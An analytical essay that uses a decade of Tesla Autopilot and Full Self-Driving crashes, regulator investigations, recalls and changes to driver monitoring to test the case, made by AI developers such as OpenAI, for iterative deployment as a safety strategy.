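# What a decade of driver-assistance crashes shows about iterative deployment as a safety strategy

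## The case for learning from release, and how failures in cars are found and fixed

Driver-assistance software steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a person behind the wheel watches over it. It has been on public roads in large numbers since 2015, when Tesla switched on Autopilot. The software has gone through many versions since then, and people have died in crashes while it was running. US agencies investigate such crashes and publish much of what they find, so outsiders can see an unusual amount of this history. The history is also relevant to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Several AI developers defend iterative deployment, which means releasing a system in steps and using what real use reveals to correct it and its successors. Carmakers have developed driver-assistance software, whose failures can kill, in much this way for a decade.

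### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has argued at length for learning from release. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what happened after the company began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a language model, in June 2020. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and because earlier influence campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles, it capped the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce. It later stopped hundreds of people who were misusing the model, many of them for purposes that had not figured prominently in its risk assessments, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. A pilot study then found that the length cap had little effect on violations of the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts might be the greater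 danger. Academic benchmarks had often failed to reflect the misuse that the company met in practice. OpenAI learned from real use that its research before release had partly misdirected its safeguards.

In a second statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, OpenAI makes the case in more general terms, writing that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company had once expected artificial general intelligence, its term for the very capable systems it hopes to build, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, earlier systems would be useful only for practice, and it would make sense to treat them with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it at first withheld a model called GPT-2. It now regards the first such intelligence as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On that view, today's system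 is enough like tomorrow's to teach something about it, and society can adapt more easily to many small changes than to one large one. The strongest form of the argument is that withholding a system is riskier than releasing it, because its failures go undiscovered until the public meets them in a more powerful system, with less experience of handling them.

The company attaches conditions to this. GPT-3 began as a private trial, and OpenAI ended the waiting list only after it was more confident it could detect misuse. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also said that some future risks might be unacceptable, in which case it might restrict a model to trusted users or test it only in controlled settings.

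The case for learning from release rests on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that release reveals failures that testing misses. The second is that the developer corrects those failures before they do serious harm and before a more capable successor inherits them. The GPT-3 history is good evidence for the first claim but weaker evidence for the second. OpenAI described better filters and revised policies, but admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse on which it had no clear policy. A developer can know about a failure for years and do nothing, or make a change that does not last. Cars allow a more demanding test of the second claim, because a crash leaves physical evidence and a public agency can force a correction.

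### Level 2 driver assistance and robotaxis

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the levels in its crash-reporting order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 1 system can help with steering or speed, but not both at once. A Level 2 system can handle both together in some circumstances, but the driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". At Level 3, the driver may hand over the driving but must take it back on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits and needs nobody ready to take over, and Level 5 removes the limits. Robotaxis are Level 4 ride-service cars that carry passengers and, once testing is over, don't rely on anyone aboard to supervise.

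Tesla's two main products are both Level 2. Autopilot combines lane steering with speed control and is meant mainly for highways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also drives on city streets and, despite its name, requires constant supervision. In *Article 39*, a submission seeking regulatory approval in Europe, Tesla explains that the level describes how the manufacturer intends to divide responsibility between driver and system, not the system's technical ability. A Level 2 car and a robotaxi could therefore make the same left turn equally well, but only the Level 2 car relies on its driver to catch a mistake.

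That division affects what a company can learn. A crash in a Level 2 car usually involves two failures, an error by the software and a driver who did not correct it, and the manufacturer may blame the driver and leave the software unchanged. When the driver does step in, there is no crash and often no public record of the error. A robotaxi company has no supervising driver to blame, and it runs its own cars, so it will almost always know about a collision. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) points out that their manufacturers may not hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them.

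### How a failure becomes a software update

Suppose a car drifts toward a barrier because its software mistakes an old, half-erased lane marking for the current one. The manufacturer can learn from this only if each step of a process succeeds. The car first has to record what its cameras saw and what the software did. The recording, or at least a complaint from the owner, has to reach the company. Engineers must then find the cause and write a correction, which they can send wirelessly to every affected car. Finally, somebody has to check that cars no longer drift at such places.

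Crash information often failed to reach the manufacturer. NHTSA found in 2022 that many Level 2 cars had little capacity to record whether the system was running or to send that information to the manufacturer. Some manufacturers received detailed data almost immediately after a crash, while others had to wait for a customer to complain, and the customer might not mention the driver-assistance system. As a result, a company with good data links can appear to have more crashes than its rivals merely because it learns of more of them.

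Tesla has built its development around such links. Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, called the method a "data engine", according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019). Engineers assemble a set of driving examples, train a neural network on it, and put the network into cars. When the network makes mistakes, they add those cases to the training set and repeat the process.

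By 2021 the loop included background testing, often called shadow mode, which the newsletter Dynamically Typed outlined from a talk by Karpathy. A new network runs in customers' cars and makes predictions without controlling anything. It might predict that a car in the next lane is about to cut in, and the software can check a few seconds later whether that car did. Engineers choose which situations trigger a recording. They turn wrong predictions into tests that later versions must pass, add similar scenes to the training data, and retrain the network. People label the recordings with help from radar readings and from neural networks too slow to run in a car. Tesla went through this cycle seven times before the first release of a new camera-based Autopilot, and ended with a million ten-second videos containing six billion labelled objects.

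In *The Future of Transport*, Tesla says the fleet that feeds this process has more than six million vehicles, which together encounter a lifetime of driving situations every ten minutes. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reported that customers had driven more than ten billion miles with FSD and were adding roughly 29 million a day by late April 2026. In January, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that safe driving without supervision would need ten billion miles of data.

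So much driving turns up rare situations that a test track would miss, but the method has limits. A network in shadow mode does not control the car, so engineers cannot learn from it how surrounding traffic would react to its driving, or how the person at the wheel would behave after weeks of trusting it. Triggers are better at finding more examples of a problem that engineers already suspect than at finding one they have not thought of. The company that wrote the correction also holds most of the evidence on whether it worked, and that evidence is fleet statistics that, as Tesla acknowledges, do not control for weather or traffic density.

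### Investigations and recalls

Outside pressure comes mainly from NHTSA, which can investigate defects and order recalls, but the first duty falls on the manufacturer. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a company must file a defect report within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. It must also offer owners a free remedy. A "recall" is this legal process and need not involve a trip to a garage. The same recall rules apply whether a company fixes a safety defect with an over-the-air update or a workshop repair, as NHTSA repeated in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

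Most recalls happen without a formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but conducted only 88 formal investigations. Its staff rank suspected defects by how badly they could hurt someone and how often they occur, and also consider whether a driver would have warning. A fault that can kill without warning gets priority even if it is rare.

A formal case normally begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators ask the manufacturer for technical documents and for its records of complaints and crashes. If they need more, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, in which they may test vehicles themselves or ask other carmakers for comparable data. Manufacturers usually agree to a recall during this exchange, before the agency has to make a formal finding. The agency calls this an "influenced recall". The regulator can later open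 a recall query to examine, among other things, whether the remedy was adequate, which makes this the most informative stage for a study of learning.

This process is slow. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in eight months, an engineering analysis in 18 and a recall query in eight. An older NHTSA training presentation gave shorter targets of four months for the first stage and 12 for the second. Government auditors who sampled investigations from 2018 to 2021 found that the agency routinely missed those earlier targets, as Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA on Deadline Failures* reported. On today's timetable, a case that goes through both stages takes 26 months, and a recall query would add another eight. A carmaker can release many versions of its software in that time, so investigators may be studying a version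 that few cars still run.

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates individual accidents. It establishes why a crash happened and recommends changes to companies and regulators, but it cannot compel anyone to follow its advice.

### The crash-reporting order of 2021

Until 2021, NHTSA learned of driver-assistance crashes haphazardly, from the news, owners' complaints, and whatever companies volunteered or sent in under general reporting rules. On June 29, 2021, it issued the Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes. The original Order, as NHTSA summarized it, covered crashes on public roads in which a Level 2 system had been in use within the previous 30 seconds. The crash also had to meet at least one of these conditions: someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, a vehicle was towed away, or a pedestrian,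 cyclist or other vulnerable road user was involved. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021).

Because of the Order's 30-second window, companies must also report crashes in which the system switched off, or the driver grabbed the wheel, shortly before impact. Under the version now in force, they must report a crash based on an allegation, including one in a lawsuit or a news story, whether or not they have verified the facts. NHTSA warns in the Order that failure to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day. By mid-May 2022, the agency had reports of 392 Level 2 crashes from 12 companies.

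The version of the Order that took effect on June 16, 2025 gives companies five days to report a crash instead of one, and they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash when a tow-away is the only reporting criterion it meets. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the government should be strengthening the program. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the Order in that form while it plans a permanent regulation. It turned down requests to collect near-miss reports and total mileage, saying that the Order is an "early-warning mechanism" and was never meant for comparing one company's safety with another's. It also rejected a proposal to drop Level 2 systems from the Order, noting that reports on them had informed numerous investigations. It expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year.

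The Order has thus made it much harder for a serious crash to go unnoticed, but it is less useful for judging whether a correction worked. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items in each report confidential, including the version of the automation system and the written account of the crash. NHTSA's guide to the public data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, shows that a redaction notice replaces entries claimed as confidential. Without the version number, an outsider cannot tell whether a car crashed before or after it received the update meant to prevent such crashes.

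### Five questions for each failure

Whether learning from release worked in a particular case depends on the answers to five questions.

1. When did the failure first become known? The date that counts is that of the first documented case, which may come years before a recall.
2. What prompted the fix? A company may act on its own fleet data, or only after a death, an investigation or a threatened recall.
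3. How long did it take? The time to fix runs from the first known failure to a correction shown to work, so sending out an update does not by itself stop the clock.
4. Who checked the fix? A regulator's test or an independent study carries more weight than the manufacturer's assurance.
5. Did the failure come back?

The first question is about the claim that release reveals failures, and the rest are about the claim that developers correct them in time. The last question is hard to answer because it depends on what counts as the same failure. A scenario-specific patch deals with one kind of crash, for instance by training the software to recognize a particular obstacle. A general fix deals with a cause that many kinds of crash share, such as drivers who stop watching the road. After a scenario-specific patch, crashes into that obstacle may stop, but drivers who aren't watching the road can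 still hit other obstacles.

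## Crashes into crossing trucks, 2016 to 2023

Between 2016 and 2023, three Tesla drivers died when their cars ran underneath tractor-trailers crossing the road ahead. Each was travelling at highway speed with Autopilot on. Newsday (2023) counted the Virginia death of July 2023 as the third of its kind. Tesla had announced a remedy four months after the first crash, so the later crashes are evidence of whether that remedy worked.

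### Williston, Florida, May 2016

Joshua Brown, 40, was driving a 2015 Model S east on US-27A near Williston on the afternoon of May 7, 2016. The highway has two lanes in each direction and a median, but side roads and private driveways open directly onto it. A truck coming the other way turned left across Brown's lanes. His car hit the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, and the underside of the trailer sheared off the car's roof.

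The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) uses data that Tesla retrieved from the car. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during that time. His last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before impact, and he did not brake or steer to avoid the truck. The weather was clear, and the investigators calculated that he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and respond. The car's collision warning and emergency braking were enabled but did not respond, and nothing in the data indicated that the software had detected the truck.

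The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on the automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

### Why the car did not detect the trailer

Brown's car had a forward camera and a radar, and its emergency braking worked only if both detected something to brake for. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of the agency's investigation into the crash, explains why a crossing trailer was unlikely to trigger the braking. The camera used a chip supplied by Mobileye, which classified objects using a large collection of images of vehicles from behind. The side of a trailer did not count as a true target in that collection. Engineers had designed the radar to detect vehicles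 moving in the same direction as the car.

A truck crossing at right angles has almost no speed along the road. On a radar that sorts objects by that speed, it looks much like a bridge or an overhead sign, and braking for every bridge would also be dangerous. Tesla publicly gave a narrower explanation, that the camera could not distinguish the trailer's white side from a bright sky, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Failed to Fix Autopilot After Fatal Crash, Engineers Say* (2023). If NHTSA's account is right, a trailer of another color might have gone undetected too.

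Engineers had known about this weakness for years. In a research project sponsored by NHTSA, whose final report was published in 2011, no configuration of automatic braking responded reliably to vehicles crossing at an intersection. The crossing vehicle entered the sensors' field of view too late, and making the brakes act sooner risked more false alarms. After Brown's death, NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers, and none had designed its emergency braking for crossing vehicles in any model through 2016. The agency also tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, and neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

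This complicates the claim that release exposes failures which testing misses. Testing had exposed the technical failure four years before Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. Real use also showed that a driver would use the system on a road with crossing traffic and stop watching, with fatal results. But NHTSA found that Tesla's engineers had already considered, while developing Autopilot, that drivers might stop paying attention or use it outside its preferred environment.

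### The September 2016 update

Tesla moved quickly. In mid-July, Elon Musk wrote that the company was working on using the radar by itself, "decoupled from camera" (Fortune, 2016). Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), published on September 11, described how version 8 of the software would do this.

The new version detected six times as many objects with the existing radar. It took a snapshot every tenth of a second and compared several in a row with the car's speed and expected path, which helped it separate solid objects from stray reflections. Bridges and signs remained a problem. Where a road dips under a bridge, the bridge can appear to be in the car's way, and satellite positioning does not measure height accurately enough to determine in time to brake whether the car will pass underneath.

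Tesla planned to start with an early form of shadow mode, comparing when the radar software would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past the same object, Tesla would add its location to a list of things to ignore. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, cars would start to brake gently on radar alone, even if the camera had detected nothing. They would brake at full force only when the estimated probability of a collision reached about 99.99 percent. Tesla wrote that with these measures a car "should almost always hit the brakes correctly".

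Musk said the changes, which also included new limits on hands-off driving, would likely have prevented Brown's death, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk Says Tesla’s New Autopilot Likely Would Have Prevented Death* (2016). He told the New York Times, in remarks quoted by Just Auto, that nobody could be absolutely certain of this. But he predicted that the radar would detect a large metal object across the road, tell it apart from an overpass, and "probably brake".

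The update reached the fleet on September 23, less than five months after the crash. A recall on NHTSA's usual timetable would have taken longer, and the plan made sensible use of fleet data. But Tesla's post gave no date for the most important step, letting radar alone apply the brakes. NHTSA also did not check the update. It had run its track tests shortly after the May crash, before version 8 existed, and its closing report describes no test of the new software against a crossing vehicle.

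### NHTSA closes its first investigation

NHTSA had opened its investigation on June 28, 2016, covering 43,781 cars. It closed the case on January 19, 2017, without identifying a defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the emergency brakes, or any incident in which they had not worked as designed. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. It reasoned that systems of the time could not be expected to brake for crossing vehicles. It also said that Autopilot required the driver's full attention and that Tesla had taken reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse, including a new penalty for drivers who ignored warnings. In its report, the agency calculated that crashes fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autopilot's steering function, but this calculation was later disputed.

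NHTSA judged Autopilot against Autopilot's design and against rival products, which made it nearly impossible for a weakness shared by the whole industry to count as a defect. Yet its report included support for a stricter standard. NHTSA cited research advising designers of Level 2 systems to consider restricting them on roads outside their intended environment, and said in a footnote that manufacturers must design "with the inattentive driver in mind". It also noted that Autopilot would operate on any type of road, and recorded without objection that the driver was responsible for choosing a suitable one.

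### Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019

Jeremy Banner was driving to work on US 441 in Delray Beach shortly after six in the morning on March 1, 2019. A truck came out of a farm's access road, slowed at a stop sign without stopping, and began to cross in front of him at about 11 mph. Banner's 2018 Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph. He took no evasive action, and the car passed under the trailer, lost its roof and coasted for 1,680 feet, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

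The driver had engaged Autopilot only about ten seconds before the crash. According to the Florida District Court of Appeal's ruling in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025), he had set the speed 14 mph above the limit, and the car detected no input from him on the wheel or pedals in the last eight seconds. Autopilot did not brake. The Washington Post's reconstruction, as summarized in DSHR's Blog (2023), found that braking 160 feet before impact would have avoided the crash. At 69 mph, a car covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds.

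Banner's Model 3 had more cameras and a newer computer than Brown's car, and Tesla had replaced Mobileye's image software with its own. Banner's crash still seems relevant to the update written for older cars, because the Model 3 also had a radar. Tesla had presented radar as the remedy because it would not need confirmation from the camera. If the method worked for that reason, it should have kept working after the cameras changed.

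Depositions in a lawsuit by Banner's family provide more direct evidence. Several Tesla engineers said the company had made no change between the two deaths to account for crossing traffic, Bloomberg reported. One of them, Chris Payne, testified in 2021 that Tesla knew cars might meet cross traffic, but that Autopilot at the time "was not designed to detect that".

This is hard to reconcile with Musk's prediction of 2016. Perhaps version 8 made cars better at detecting obstacles without making them respond dependably to a crossing truck. Or perhaps it helped some older cars, and Tesla failed to carry the improvement over to new ones. Either way, a new Tesla still had the failure almost three years after Brown's death. The update may have prevented other collisions, which would have left no accidents to investigate, but it did not end the problem.

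The courts have also considered how much Tesla knew. The trial judge called the two crashes "eerily similar" and thought it reasonable to conclude that Tesla was "acutely aware" of the cross-traffic problem, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence that Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023). He allowed the family to seek punitive damages. The Florida District Court of Appeal reversed that order in February 2025, holding that the evidence did not show Tesla knew, or should have known, that its driver-assistance features were likely to cause death or great bodily injury. In Florida, punitive damages for negligence require conduct as bad as criminal manslaughter, so a company could know about a fault and leave it in place without meeting that standard.

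### Warrenton, Virginia, July 2023

On July 19, 2023, Pablo Teodoro III, 57, was driving a 2023 Model Y on US 29 near Warrenton when a tractor-trailer pulled out of a truck stop, Law & Crime reported. Sheriff's investigators got a warrant for the car's data recorder and found that Autopilot had been in use. The car had been going 70 mph in a 45 mph zone. Its brakes came on one second before impact and slowed it only a little, according to KVIA. The investigators knew Teodoro had taken some action in that last second, but not what it was.

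NHTSA inspected the car and the site. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarizes the agency's later and much larger investigation of Autopilot. In it, NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it. The agency gave the crash as an example from a group of 211 in which the front of a Tesla had struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. It explained that such crashes are often severe when a disengaged driver meets a situation that Autopilot cannot detect or handle, because neither the driver nor Autopilot reacts appropriately. NHTSA did not specify what the cameras had registered at Warrenton.

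The 2016 remedy was no longer available because Tesla had removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021. Teslarati reported that the cars relied on eight cameras after early tests in which cars without radar performed more accurately. Andrej Karpathy defended the change by citing the volume of video used to train Tesla's networks, more than 1.5 petabytes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*.

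A camera-only system avoids radar's problem with bridges, but its software must work out from images both that something blocks the lane and how far away it is. This is difficult with a trailer seen from the side, because its large, plain surface has few details for judging distance and the road remains visible underneath. That is a plausible reason for a camera system to respond late, though NHTSA's findings do not establish that it was the reason here.

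### Keeping Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic

The three cars had different sensors and software, but all three crashes happened on roads where vehicles could enter from the side. The NTSB had identified this factor in September 2017. Engineers call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain. Tesla's manual said that Autopilot's steering function was for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps and nothing crosses, but the software did not enforce this. On his last trip, Brown had used Autopilot on a road with no center divider and then on US-27A, which has a divider but also junctions and driveways. ISHN quoted Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, as saying that safeguards should have kept the system off certain roads.

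The NTSB therefore recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to limit their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the carmakers had done so. After the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB found that Tesla's failure to add the safeguards and NHTSA's failure to develop a verification method had contributed to Banner's death.

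Tesla could have restricted Autopilot by road type mostly with technology its cars already had. The cars combined satellite positioning, commercial map data and camera readings of speed signs to identify the type of road and its speed limit, and the software used this information to cap Autopilot's speed. On the undivided road where Brown was driving, for instance, Autopilot could go no more than 5 mph over the limit. Autopilot also would not start unless the driver had fastened the seat belt. The software could similarly have kept Autopilot from starting on roads that traffic could cross, and handed control back to the driver with enough warning when a suitable road was about to end.

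Tesla's software classed US-27A as a "preferred" road, on which it allowed speeds up to 90 mph, so barring Autopilot from non-preferred roads would not have stopped Brown from using it there. Tesla would still have had to sort roads by whether traffic could cross them and handle errors in the map. Version 8 took more account of road type, but only in timing its warnings to inattentive drivers. The NTSB found that a driver could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

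Tesla argues that the driver, who supervises a Level 2 system, should also decide whether the road is suitable. In the Banner case, the company said it had told Banner how to decide. Before first using the steering function, he had to accept a message that it was designed for highways with a center divider, clear lane markings and "no cross-traffic". The manual gave further warnings, and the car displayed a reminder to keep his hands on the wheel each time he engaged the function. The Florida District Court of Appeal accepted that Tesla had warned repeatedly against misuse, that such warnings were industry practice and that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art".

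This position has some merit. A driver can see roadworks or heavy rain that a map does not show, and a ban would take Autopilot away from attentive drivers on long, quiet divided highways. A ban also would not have guaranteed that the three men survived, because Banner and Teodoro were well over the speed limit and the truck drivers in both Florida crashes had failed to yield.

But the argument depends on drivers reading, remembering and obeying the warnings. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, doubted in a separate statement that many owners read the manual, and pointed out that US-27A is arguably a highway anyway. The later message to Banner was much clearer, since it described the hazard that killed him. But he had to accept it before his first use of the steering function, perhaps long before the morning of the crash, and the car still let him engage Autopilot on a road with cross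 traffic. He died about ten seconds later, which left very little time for a reminder to watch the road to make a difference. A restriction by road type would have applied as soon as he tried to engage Autopilot.

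## How Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention

Tesla let drivers choose which roads to use Autopilot on, so its safety depended heavily on whether they were watching the road. This dependence on the driver is why Level 2 cars have driver monitoring, which checks that the driver is paying attention. Tesla revised its checks repeatedly between 2015 and 2026, tightening them after fatal crashes and under pressure from NHTSA, and relaxing some when customers complained.

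### What a steering-wheel sensor measures

Autopilot at first checked for attention by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. According to the NTSB, the weight of the driver's hands resting on the wheel was enough for the sensor to detect. If the sensor registered nothing for a set time, the car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel", then chimed, chimed again more loudly, and eventually slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. In Joshua Brown's car, a driver could reset this sequence any number of times by touching the wheel.

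Many drivers took the message as a request for a firmer grip. Engadget's *Tesla Autopilot nags drivers to hold the wheel more often* (2018) quotes one who complained of needing a "white knuckle death grip" to stop the warnings. But squeezing a wheel does not turn it, so an attentive driver whose hands pull equally on both sides may still get a warning, while a driver reading a phone with one hand hanging from the rim may get none. Any object that pulls on the wheel in a similar way would also prevent the warning.

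The NTSB concluded in 2017 that steering-wheel torque was a "poor surrogate" for engagement, because driving is a visual task and people can touch a wheel without looking at the road. It also cited research showing that people are bad at passively monitoring automation, so designers should expect attention to lapse. On Brown's last trip, the car displayed its message seven times and sounded the first chime six times. It never sounded the second chime, because Brown applied enough force each time to reset the system. He once went almost six minutes without the sensor detecting his hands.

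### The decision against eye tracking

Some Tesla developers worried as early as 2015 that Autopilot had too few safeguards to keep drivers attentive, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost*, which summarized a May 2018 Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Engineers had discussed adding a camera system to track the driver's eyes and more sensors in the steering wheel. Thubron's *Tesla refutes reports it rejected extra autopilot safety features over costs* recounted that executives including Elon Musk rejected these ideas as too expensive, ineffective and likely to annoy drivers.

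Musk disputed that cost was one of the reasons, writing that Tesla had rejected eye tracking "for being ineffective, not for cost", in a tweet reproduced by the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club (2018). Tesla told the Journal that it had explored many technologies before choosing the wheel sensor with visual and audible alerts.

In both accounts, Tesla considered tracking drivers' eyes and decided against it. If the Journal's sources were right about the date, Tesla's engineers may have proposed a remedy before any of the crashes that later exposed the problem. It is harder to judge whether eye tracking was good enough at the time. The NTSB noted that researchers had long used it in driving simulators, and by 2017 Cadillac had announced a car with an infrared camera that followed the driver's head.

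### Shorter intervals and a lockout, September 2016

Version 8, the software update that followed Brown's death, also changed the warnings. Previously, a driver travelling faster than 45 mph could leave the wheel untouched for one to five minutes before the first message appeared. At lower speeds on a straight road, no message appeared. According to the NTSB, version 8 showed the message at highway speed after three minutes behind another car or two minutes on an open road. Electrek's *Tesla’s latest Autopilot update comes with more ‘nag’* (2018) gave one minute for the open road.

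Tesla also added a lockout for drivers who ignored three audible warnings within an hour. They would have to pull over and restart the car before they could use Autopilot's steering again, Musk explained on a call reported by Consumer Reports. If the lockout had applied to Brown, and if answering a chime late counted as ignoring it, he would have lost the steering function after some of his six chimes, before he reached the truck. Musk's claim that the update would likely have saved Brown is therefore more plausible for the lockout than for the radar. But a driver could have avoided the lockout by touching the wheel sooner, still without looking up.

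At Brown's speed of 74 mph, a car covers almost two and a half miles in two minutes. A United Nations regulation then about to take effect in Europe required lane-keeping systems to warn drivers after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to switch off after a minute.

In September 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. Two years later Tesla had not replied, according to Fortune (2019), while the board had classed the recommendation to the other carmakers as "Open-Acceptable".

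### Mountain View, California, March 2018

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, was driving his Model X on US 101 in Mountain View on the morning of March 23, 2018. Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and a left exit ramp. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, and then collided with two other cars. Witnesses pulled Huang out before fire engulfed the car, but he died in hospital. One of the other drivers had minor injuries.

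Huang had experienced this problem before. KQED reported that his family's lawyer told investigators Huang had said to his wife that the car veered toward the same barrier in the mornings. He had also described the problem to his brother, and had discussed with a friend who owned a Model X how a software patch had made the car veer. ABC7 News, citing the investigators' documents, reported that on earlier trips he had taken the wheel and corrected the error.

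A customer had found a dangerous fault, and suspected an update of causing it, before anyone was hurt. His repeated corrections at one spot on the highway were the kind of signal that should be easy to detect in fleet data. The error was still there on March 23, whatever data Tesla had received.

The crash also shows that knowing about a danger may do little to keep a driver attentive. Huang had unusually good reason to watch the road at that exit, but the strategy game Three Kingdoms was active on his phone during the commute, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. The wheel sensor detected no hands in the last six seconds before the crash, and the car sped up from 62 mph to 70.8 mph in the last three.

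In February 2020 the NTSB attributed the crash to the limitations of Autopilot, which had steered into the wedge, and to Huang's failure to respond. It said he was probably distracted by the game and relied too much on the system. It found that Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" had contributed by making it easier for him to become complacent, and that California agencies had made his injuries worse by leaving a damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier. It also criticized federal regulators, who had guidelines but no firm rules for such systems (Beene and Levin, 2020).

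### More warnings, and complaints about them

In June 2018 Tesla cut the interval again. Electrek reported that the message now appeared after 15 to 20 seconds without force on the wheel. Consumer Reports put the visual warning at 30 seconds and the audible one at 45, according to Fox Business' *Tesla tweaks ‘Autopilot’ warnings after fatal crash, user complaints*. Even the shortest of these intervals was more than twice as long as Huang's final lapse.

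The update came days after the NTSB published its preliminary report on Huang's death. Tesla said only that it continuously updated its cars "based on data". A few days is very little time to write and test new software, so if the crash prompted the change, Tesla had probably begun work before the report appeared.

Owners complained, and one told Musk that the warnings put him off using Autopilot. Musk replied that Tesla "can't make system too annoying or people won't use it", which he said would harm safety, but that it also couldn't let people become complacent. That month the company changed the message to ask for light force on the wheel. Electrek reported that Tesla later made the warnings easier to dismiss without holding the wheel.

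Musk has a point, because a driver who switches Autopilot off loses whatever protection it offers. But he assumes that an inattentive person is safer with Autopilot than without it, which is disputed. Tesla also had to choose between annoying drivers and letting them become complacent partly because of the sensor it used. A shorter interval between warnings interrupts attentive drivers as often as inattentive ones, whereas a camera that tracks the eyes can leave attentive drivers alone.

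Drivers also had to push the wheel hard enough for the sensor to register it, but pushing too hard switched off Autopilot's steering. In rival cars that NHTSA tested, the system let the driver steer and then resumed by itself. The agency said in 2024 that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

NHTSA also had evidence that the shorter intervals had not solved the problem. It reviewed frontal crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 and had adequate data on 109 of them. In 59 of those, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. Drivers had crashed even though they met Tesla's criteria for engagement, and NHTSA called the company an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a system that allowed drivers so much freedom. These crashes cannot show how many others the warnings prevented.

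### The cabin camera

The Model 3 already had a camera facing the driver in 2018, as Electrek pointed out at the time, and Tesla later used it to monitor attention. By the December 2023 Autopilot recall, which tightened several checks, Tesla would suspend a driver's use of Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a camera was available. The Model Y manual says the car will display a reminder to pay attention if the camera detects a handheld device while Autopilot is on.

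A camera comes closer than a torque sensor to measuring attention, but it needs a clear view. NHTSA tested cars with the lens obscured and found no difference in when warnings began before and after the recall (*Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024). Popa (2026) reported in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that owners have also fooled the system with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves.

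### Looser rules under Full Self-Driving

Around the start of 2023, a Twitter user suggested that people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with FSD should stop getting warnings to hold the wheel. Musk agreed and said an update was coming, and NHTSA began asking questions (Bishop, 2023, *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*). Experienced drivers may know better where the software fails, as Huang did, but they have also had more time to get used to trusting it.

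Musk went further in November 2025, telling shareholders that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road". He said Tesla would look at its safety statistics and expected to allow texting within a month or two. He called texting the "killer" application because it was what people wanted to do. On December 4, a user asked whether FSD version 14.2.1 allowed texting while driving. Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

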